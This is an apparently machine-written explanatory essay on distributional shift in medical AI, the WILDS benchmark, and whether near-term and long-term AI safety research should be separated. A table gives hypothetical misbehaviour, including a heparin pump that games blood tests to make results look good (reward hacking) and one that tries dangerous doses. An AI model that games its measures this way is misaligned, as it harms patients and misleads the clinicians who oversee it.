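If the first two models agree on 82% of patients, and each agrees with the third on 74%, the first model's error rate is 10%. A hospital could calculate this without any confirmed diagnoses. But the method fails if the models share a shortcut. Three networks that all rely on chest drains would make the same mistakes, so they would agree with one another and appear accurate.

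Amodei and colleagues expect the research proposed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. They say that researchers can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents, which can make the discussion needlessly speculative. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah's announcement of the paper for Google, called all five of its problems long-term research questions. A Future of Life Institute grant supported Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors.

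### Distributional shift as a problem for hospitals

Challen and colleagues brought these ideas to specialists in patient safety in January 2019. They credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the concept of distributional shift and adapt all five of its problems to medicine. But they treat distributional shift as a short-term issue and the other four as long-term ones:

| Problem | When it matters in medicine | Example |
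|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | Short term | A model that predicts kidney injury becomes less accurate as disease patterns change |
| Negative side effects | Long term | An automatic ventilator keeps oxygen levels up but damages the lungs |
| Reward hacking | Long term | A pump gives the blood thinner heparin just before each blood test, so the results look good |
| Unsafe exploration | Long term | A heparin pump tries dangerously large doses to see what happens |
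| Unscalable oversight | Long term | An insulin pump needs the patient to record everything they eat |

The last four examples are hypothetical, because hospitals were not yet using systems that act on their own and keep learning. The kidney example comes from a study by Davis and colleagues, in which false positives increased as kidney injury became less common.

Challen and colleagues give uneven evidence for distributional shift. Besides the tank story, they mention a sepsis system that was trained on intensive care patients and still worked at a community hospital, which shows that a change of setting does not always cause a failure. They advise that a system should refuse to predict when an input is too unlike its training data. Google's retinal system already rejected poor photographs, and its use in the Thai clinics showed that such refusals can burden patients.

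Suchi Saria and Adarsh Subbaswamy gave a tutorial on safe and reliable machine learning at a computer science conference the same year. In 2021, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the letter by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues that linked Michigan's pause in sepsis alerts to dataset shift. According to Halamka and Cerrato's *Shift Happens*, the letter describes 14 ways dataset shift can arise, in three groups: changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. For example, a hospital might buy a new model of X-ray scanner, merge with another hospital, or change the standard sets of tests its doctors order.

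Halamka and Cerrato, who work at Mayo Clinic Platform, add failures from Mayo itself. A palliative care model trained on patients from the local community did not work well across Mayo's health system, where patients differed in how ill they were. Another algorithm broke when a software update changed the format of some results. A company ran its stroke detector on CT scans from ten Mayo patients known to have had strokes, and the detector identified only one.

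Ten patients are enough to show that something was badly wrong, because a detector with a true sensitivity of 80% would find one or none of ten strokes only about four times in a million. Mayo had reduced its radiation dose to a quarter of the industry standard to protect patients, and the company had not trained its detector on such low-dose images. Noise in a CT scan is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, so a quarter of the dose roughly doubles the noise. The trial took place before Mayo relied on the detector, and is the kind of local test that Youssef and colleagues recommend.

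Halamka and Cerrato also say that COVID-19 made Epic's sepsis model "ineffective". The surge in alerts at the 24 hospitals does not establish that.

### WILDS: a benchmark based on real applications

Experience in hospitals also influenced machine learning research. *WILDS* first notes that developers often train a medical model on patients from a few hospitals and then want to use it at others, and cites the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. Its next example is the wildlife camera study by Sara Beery and colleagues. Beery co-wrote *WILDS*, as did Percy Liang, who helped organise the 2016 workshops. The introduction justifies the project by the accuracy of systems in use and gives no reasons related to future AI.

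Many earlier benchmarks used artificial shifts. Researchers recoloured handwritten digits, for instance, or trained a network on cartoons and tested it on photographs. Such tests make it easy to isolate one cause, but a model that performs well on blurred images may still fail on a new dataset. *WILDS* cites a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

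The researchers worked with specialists in each field to choose ten datasets that met three criteria:

1. The shift causes a large drop in performance.
2. The task and the measure of success reflect a real use.
3. The training data come from several sources, with labels saying which, so that a training method has a chance of learning what stays the same.

| Dataset | Task | How the test data differ | Measure |
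|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Identify animals | New cameras | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour in tissue | New hospital | Average accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment that cells received | New laboratory batches | Accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict the properties of molecules | New molecular structures | Average precision |
| GlobalWheat | Find heads of wheat in photographs | New countries | Accuracy, averaged over photo sessions |
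| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Particular groups mentioned | Worst result for any group |
| FMoW | Identify land use from satellite images | Later years, all regions | Accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | New countries | Lower of the urban and rural correlations |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | New reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
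| Py150 | Complete computer code | New software projects | Accuracy on class and method names |

To describe these shifts in one framework, the researchers treat every dataset as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions. If P_d is the distribution in domain d, and q_d is that domain's share of the data, then

P_train = Σ q_d(train) P_d and P_test = Σ q_d(test) P_d

In **domain generalization**, the test domains, such as a new hospital, are absent from the training data, and the usual aim is low average error. In **subpopulation shift**, every test domain also appears in the training data but in different proportions, and the aim is to do well even in the worst domain. On satellite images, one network was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, its worst region, so its score was 32.8%.

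*WILDS* includes only datasets in which the shift caused an appreciable drop in performance. The researchers examined and excluded others, including datasets for recognising objects from a car in new locations and for judging whether Yelp reviews by new users were favourable. The benchmark therefore shows that large drops occur in many fields, but not how common they are. Yu and colleagues' review of radiology algorithms is better evidence of how often they occur.

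*WILDS* reports that existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar data, even though its datasets include source or group labels that many developers lack. These methods may still help in some cases, but earlier results for skin photographs and chest X-rays were also often disappointing.

### Two reasons for the same research

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) names four research areas: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering systems) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in how people deploy systems). It defines machine learning safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are rare but serious events.

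Yet the paper's introduction begins with present uses in medicine, on roads and in military command centres, where unsafe systems could cause needless deaths, and it calls robustness a long-standing challenge. A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) published a guide to analysing existential risks from AI. The guide draws on methods engineers already use to analyse hazards in ordinary systems.

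The applied failures gave this research an independent urgency, at least in the sense that they clearly justified it on their own. A hospital whose stroke detector misses nine of ten stroke patients has to fix it, whatever its staff think about superintelligence. Halamka and Cerrato rely entirely on reasons of this kind, and so does the introduction to *WILDS*.

Historical independence is harder to establish. Liang worked on both the 2016 workshops and *WILDS*, and CSER co-sponsored the second workshop to bring safety into mainstream research. Concern about long-term risk may therefore have helped train researchers who later studied hospitals. But researchers were already working on dataset shift because of problems with spam filters and brain–computer interfaces, and Zech and Beery each studied a practical problem in their own field. The sponsors probably sped up part of the work, but nothing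 suggests that the rest depended on them.

### Should researchers separate near-term and long-term concerns?

One argument for separating failures in current systems from risks posed by future ones is that the evidence differs. Researchers can measure how much accuracy a pneumonia detector loses at a new hospital, but they can't run that test on a system that doesn't exist yet. Debating the two together can obscure which failures are documented and which are speculative. Steinhardt's reason for separating them was that a risk to much of humanity would justify precautions that a local failure would not.

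Another worry is that long-term concerns attract too much attention. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an opinion piece, argues that a focus on extinction becomes counterproductive if it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. It proposes broadening the field rather than dividing it, and suggests that visible short-term benefits could help sustain investment in long-term safety.

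Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that the two communities should work together more closely because their problems are connected. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had said in the 2016 Future of Life Institute interview that many people care mainly about short-term questions, so anyone worried about the long term should ask what would get those people to act.

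Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected in 2020 that "near-term" and "long-term" combine separate questions about how capable AI systems are and how soon, how certain and how extreme their effects will be. Dataset shift shows why separating these questions matters. The sepsis alert was a simple model with immediate and well-documented problems. The imagined power-grid failure would be extreme but might involve a system not much more advanced than today's. Calling one near-term and the other long-term hides their common cause, which is a system relying on its predictions when the data is unfamiliar.

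*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a simple definition under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many researchers and organisations instead describe the goal of AI safety in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. Testing a skin classifier on dark skin counts as AI safety research under the simple definition, but under the other description it counts only if it also helps with future systems.

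*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) argues on technical grounds for cooperation between researchers in the two fields. It connects specific causes of distribution shift to specific safety problems in two ways. In some cases, a method for handling a shift also achieves a safety goal. In others, the two problems have consistent definitions, so researchers can adapt methods from either field for use in the other. The paper's aim of bringing the two research communities closer suggests that they were still largely separate.

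The benefit of cooperation across fields depends on the remedy. A method that detects unfamiliar inputs could be useful in both a hospital and an autonomous robot, but resetting a mammography threshold after a software upgrade solves a problem specific to mammography machines.

Many of the newest studies are about specific problems in hospitals, including the 2026 work on chest drains, declining calibration and Epic's new sepsis model.
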